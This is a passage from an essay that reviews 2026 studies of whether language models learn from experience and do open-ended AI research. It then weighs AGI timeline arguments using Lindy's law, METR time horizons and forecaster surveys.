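gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40% without experience and 55% with it, it has captured a quarter of the possible improvement. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It should need fewer queries as it learns these habits, but halfway through some of the names and formats change. Averaged over six such tasks, these were the gains for three models:

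| Model | Whole history in the prompt | Model keeps its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

All three models learned something with fixed weights, but they missed most of the possible improvement. The agents often persisted in early mistakes despite feedback, or failed to reuse what they had found. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the first two models in the table, but GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with a memory system called Mem0, practically the same as with its full history. Keeping everything also becomes impossible once the history no longer fits in the prompt, which would probably happen over six months of office work.

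How much a fixed-weight model learns from experience depends heavily on what the experience contains. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models one example of a computation and then asked them to do the same computation on new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new cases when the example included an explanation and code, but only 6% when it included just the answer. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 78% and 34%. A model that has the code may only need to adapt it, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the models learned the computation in any depth. The results do suggest that a firm with good written procedures could teach a fixed-weight model a lot, while a firm that only tells the model whether its work was right would teach it much less.

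Cheng and colleagues also tested whether solving mysteries by asking questions makes a model better at the next mystery. After six earlier stories and their solutions, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37 out of 100 on a new one, compared with 24 without them. For the other four models, the change was too small or too variable to distinguish from zero.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use. It compared agents that kept their files and conversation from earlier tasks with copies that started each task without them. The study measured speed by averaging an agent's best score so far over the whole time allowed, usually 30 minutes. With that limit, an agent that reaches 80 points after 6 minutes and never improves gets 64, while one that takes 12 minutes gets 48.

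Keeping the experience raised this average by 7.5 points for Claude Opus 5, 6.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.3 for Kimi K3. But the experienced agents' average lead shrank from 24 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 points at the deadline. Opus 5 and Sol submitted slightly worse final solutions with experience than without it. The smaller gains in speed may also be partly chance, because Sol's gain varied by up to 7.1 points when Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison. The agents apparently learned how to get started quickly, but they didn't become better at the job.

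*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five connected assignments in one professional role. In one task, an engineer lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, and later uses the list to repair the chip's design and write a warning to customers. Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments and finishing 28 whole tasks when it had one chance to revise failed work after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

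These scores may understate how well agents learn. To pass an assignment, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist of about 27, so one that gets each item right 97% of the time would pass only 44% of assignments (0.97^27). A failure also ends the task, and all the remaining assignments count as failed. Opus 5 passed 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second, third, fourth and fifth assignments it reached. These rates give no sign that it got worse as a task went on, though the tasks it failed early may have been the harder ones. The *Continual Learning Exam* reports no results for agents that start each task afresh, and acknowledges that such a comparison would be needed to measure what retained knowledge contributed.

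None of the four studies included GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable models, and none lasted close to six months. Opus 5 took about 59 hours to complete all 120 tasks, or about half an hour per task, whereas an employee works about 1,000 hours in six months. Half an hour may be too short for the benefits of notes to appear, or for their faults to accumulate.

### Tests that could settle it

A better experiment would put new employees and three copies of one model in the same job for six months, at a firm whose working methods aren't public. One copy would start afresh every day. A second would keep notes. A third would keep notes and be trained each week on its own experience. Each month, the employees and the models would do the same new tasks, and experts would mark the results without knowing where they came from.

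If the second copy improved about as much as the employees, and the third did no better, external memory would be enough for that job. If the second copy stopped improving after a few weeks while the third continued, that would be strong evidence that the weights need to change. If both stopped early, the obstacle would probably be something else, such as models' inability to reliably judge their own work, which Greenblatt points out, or a training method that teaches the model too little from each example. The testers would also need to check old skills, in case the weekly training had erased them.

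This experiment wouldn't settle the argument about entirely new concepts, because an ordinary job may not contain any. To test that, developers could train a model on data that excludes linear algebra. Byrnes's broader claim would be wrong if that model could solve hard new problems with only textbooks and its own notes in the prompt. If it failed, but succeeded after training on the same textbooks, that would be good evidence that the understanding has to be in the weights.

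Byrnes also suggested a test of his claim about imitation that would take fewer resources. Researchers would show the transformer only the early part of a Q-network's learning, before the Q-network plays well, and then let the transformer keep playing. If the transformer's scores kept rising well past anything in its training data, as the Q-network's own scores would, it would have learned how to learn.

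## AI research done by AI agents, and what forecasts assume about generalisation

If language models can't learn on the job as people do, someone, possibly a language model, may invent a method that lets them. AI research therefore matters more for forecasts than any other kind of work. A model that generalised poorly in most fields but did AI research well might find a way to fix that weakness, which would then only delay AGI. But inventing a new way of learning is among the most unfamiliar kinds of work, so it may require the ability to generalise that the model lacks.

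Most tests of AI agents' research ability use tasks that a program can score, such as making a small language model train faster, and agents have beaten human experts at some of these. Researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents real research questions whose answers nobody had published.

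### Two papers that the agents could not have read

The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first was whether developers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The alarm had to work without the correct answers and ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy.

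For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had its own computer, web access, $3,000 for its own reasoning and a separate budget for experiments. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if reviewing for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to AI reviewing tools and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, though nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that one would.

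The reviewers still rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

In the first paper, the agent had picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without a good reason. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, which could make its control over the trait look stronger than it was. By the paper's own account, changing the weights also worked no better than an existing method in a fair comparison, so the reviewer wondered what the new method was for.

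In the second, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". He agreed from experience that those particular signals don't work, but the agent's conclusion was much too broad. The alarm it proposed instead was close to methods other researchers had already published.

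Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents did worse once they had some results. The first agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with over 100 hours left. Neither went back to seek a fundamentally different approach. An AI reviewer that saw only the drafts never accepted one, and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

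Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, to check whether the first harness had limited Claude's performance. Sol found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes. But Sol spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, before it could test its ideas properly, and this run also produced no original contribution.

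### How far this was a failure to generalise

Some of these mistakes have little to do with unfamiliar problems. Both of Claude's papers exceeded the page limit, although the agents had been told the limit. The poor use of time may come from training on text by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The failure to find a new approach when the first ones didn't work is more relevant, because finding one resembles what Chollet meant by assembling a new procedure when no template fits. But the researchers disagreed about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or excessive attachment to an early idea.

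The study is also small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. No person took the same test, and a researcher with only six days might also have failed. But the agents left time and money unused, and the main objections were to their choices rather than the number of experiments they ran. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The team also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

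If models can recognise bad research more reliably than they can produce good research, developers could improve them by using the AI reviewer's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A proper test would include papers that deserve acceptance.

Agents that can't do open-ended research might still speed up AI development a great deal. Nobody outside AI companies knows how much of their progress comes from new ideas and how much from many small improvements that a program can measure.

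### What the companies say about their own research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution because the AI reviewer in Kirgis's study mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

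The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, so the claim doesn't cover the choices that Kirgis's agents made badly.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, on the other hand, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. This is compatible with the 26% figure. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

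speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If s, the share of research work that AI takes over, is 26%, research goes at most 1.35 times as fast, even if the AI finishes its share instantly. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half the work, and a tenfold increase would require at least 90%. This is only an illustration, because real research isn't a single queue of tasks, but it shows why the last few tasks that need people could matter so much. If those tasks are choosing what to try and recognising when it has failed, better engineering alone won't remove the limit on speed.

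### Why generality became a question about dates

In June 2024 the blogger eggsyntax argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that forecasts of AGI depend on whether language models can do general reasoning. If they can, larger models might soon do the work of an AI researcher, which would accelerate progress. If they can't, and neither scale nor extra tools can make up for it, AGI will need at least one major breakthrough first. eggsyntax was unsure whether they can, mainly because of their failures at planning and ARC-AGI puzzles. The post gave a 65% chance that the existing architecture, with tools, would become able to do original AI research.

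Five months later, after o1-preview solved about half of the disguised planning problems, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) raised this to 80%. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax later gave an 85% chance that language models would contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they would reach AGI, if data and computing don't run short. Eggsyntax defines AGI as a system that can match most people at most mental tasks.

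None of these estimates has a date, and eggsyntax admitted that "original AI research" was too vague to bet on. Kirgis's agents produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers and might count as original research, but nothing close to a publishable paper.

The later estimates also assume that models will keep becoming reliable at things they could previously do only sometimes, as happened with planning puzzles. This is less certain to happen with judgement about research, because developers have no exact way to grade it.

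### The case for a plateau

In March 2025 Ruthenis, another blogger, argued in *A Bear Case* that existing methods would not lead to AGI. He thought language models were good at scattered tasks and close variants of them, roughly those whose solutions were in the training data. A model could therefore do one task well and fail at a very similar one, even if anyone who could do the first could also do the second. He argued that people overestimate how far the models generalise because they don't realise how much the training data contains.

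He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in fixed settings, but not to help much where answers are hard to check. He thought long projects would remain difficult because the situation gradually becomes more complicated than any template the model has stored. He predicted that language models would be very useful tools by the 2030s, but that AGI would need a different approach, which he guessed was 5 to 15 years away.

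*A Bear Case* makes one explicit exception to its predictions. Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know what would follow and his other predictions might be wrong, but he didn't expect this to happen. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a large step towards that exception, though it doesn't mean AI has solved mathematics. It also counts against his prediction that reports of models innovating by themselves would turn out to be misleading, but Alpöge's guidance makes it an imperfect test.

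Kirgis's results fit his view much better, since the agents were good at engineering and bad at work that could not be graded automatically. The case for a plateau is now strongest for such work, and much weaker for language models' abilities in general.

### A method more like the brain's

Byrnes also expects language models to fall short of AGI, for which he sets a high bar. His example is an AI that can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a much better way of learning than theirs must exist because the human brain uses one. One brain design has learned farming, computing and rocketry, although evolution prepared it for none of them. The instructions for building a brain also fit in a relatively small genome, so he thinks its central learning method must be fairly simple.

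Byrnes guesses that someone who knew this method could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take at most about 30 person-years of research. He expects this to happen in 5 to 25 years, though without much confidence. His low opinion of language models therefore makes him more worried about sudden progress.

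The brain is good evidence that a better method is possible, but it doesn't show how soon anyone will discover it, since even a simple idea can take centuries to find. Byrnes's estimate of the computing power needed also depends on his theory of what the brain computes, which other researchers dispute.

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to find the method themselves. He thinks they will help researchers much as programming libraries do. Chollet similarly predicts that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" are still well out of reach. When people asked why nobody had found the method already, Byrnes replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize. Claude then helped to prove it. His comparison still shows that an important idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but it now also suggests that a language model might help to find it.

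If training takes as little computing as Byrnes thinks, agents could test thousands of possible methods and have a program measure how well each one learns. Part of the search would then be the kind of research agents already do well. This would work only if partly correct versions of the method scored better than wrong ones, because otherwise the scores would give the agents almost no guidance until they found the whole method.

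### Whether a new method must be far away

People who think language models can't become AGI often conclude that AGI is too distant to worry about. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will typically last about T more. In its usual form,

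chance of a change within t years = t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so the formula gives about a 25% chance of an advance that large within five years. He concluded that even people who expect AGI to need such an advance should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive by the early 2030s.

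Once found, the idea would still have to be developed. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* had earlier argued more loosely that 10 or 20 years is enough time for someone to invent a technique, refine it and scale it up.

The rule is a very rough guide because it uses only the age of the last advance. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976 the rule would have given even odds of the next advance by 1985. He can reply that far more people now work on AI and AI systems are starting to help them. His figures are still useful against anyone who is certain that a new method will take decades.

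A stronger objection is that AGI may need several new ideas. Possible gaps include continual learning, sample efficiency, learning from video, reliability, and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large task into smaller ones at many levels. If each of the five needs its own advance as big as the transformer, the formula gives each advance a 53% chance of arriving within ten years. If the advances are independent, the chance of getting all five in that time is about 4%. But if one better way of learning would supply most of them, as Byrnes expects, the chance is much closer to 53%. The argument for long timelines therefore depends heavily on how many separate ideas are missing, which nobody knows.

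### Extrapolated trends and surveys

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, tracks their progress using the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

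If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested that model, and doubles every d months, then m months later it is

16 × 2^(m/d) hours

Recent measurements suggest a doubling time of about four months, while the average from 2019 to 2025 was about seven. Continuing each trend gives these dates:

| Task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
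| A year of work (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

Forecasting AGI from these dates requires assuming that progress on METR's tasks carries over to longer and messier work. Ruthenis doubts this, because the tasks come in unusually clean settings where a correct solution is the easiest path. Kirgis's agents also failed mostly because of poor early choices, and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index showed that the kind of work can matter more than its length. A model might therefore manage a year-long programming task before it can do a week of good research. Most jobs also require succeeding more than half the time.

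Surveys can allow for missing ideas, because they include people who think current methods will be enough and people who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, asks about two weaker or differently defined kinds of AGI. These were their medians in mid-2026:

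| Forecasters | What counts as AGI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Passing a short list of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Passing harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

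The first two medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that assumption, experts would give AGI even odds of arriving by a year somewhat later than 2050. Much of the difference between the surveys comes from how they define AGI. An AI could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse at accounting than a good accountant. None of the definitions directly requires a system to learn as efficiently as a person, so someone whose definition does may expect AGI even later.

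The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than experts predict. It is weaker evidence about the dates they forecast for AGI, which also depend on whether high scores carry over to performance in whole occupations.

### Combining the two possibilities

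A forecaster who isn't sure whether AGI needs a new idea can treat the two possibilities separately. If q is the probability that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by a given date is

P = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where a is the chance of AGI by that date if no new idea is needed, and b is the chance if one is. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a is 80% for the end of 2035. The table gives P for different values of q and b:

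| | b = 5% | b = 25% | b = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 20% | 20% | 36% | 64% |
| q = 50% | 43% | 53% | 70% |
| q = 80% | 65% | 69% | 76% |

If a missing idea is very hard to find (b = 5%), raising q from 20% to 80% more than triples the chance of AGI. If it is fairly easy to find (b = 60%), the same change adds only 12 percentage points. So eggsyntax's question about general reasoning is decisive only for people who think new methods take a long time to discover. Someone who simply extends METR's trend to AGI either sets q close to 100% or assumes, as Alexander does, that a new method would appear soon after the old ones stopped working.

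AI research by agents connects the two halves of the formula, because a language model that can't become AGI itself might still find the method that leads to AGI, which would raise b. Kirgis's results are a reason not to raise b much based on mid-2026 models, though the Riemann proof suggests that these models' help isn't negligible.

The formula also shows how much certainty an extreme forecast requires. Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by about 2032 below 0.1%, using a demanding definition that requires human levels of sample efficiency and reliability. Even if current methods had only a 50% chance of producing AGI by then, assuming no new idea is needed, these sceptics would have to be more than 99.8% sure that a new idea is needed. They would also have to be almost certain that nobody, human or AI, will find it and put it to use in time.
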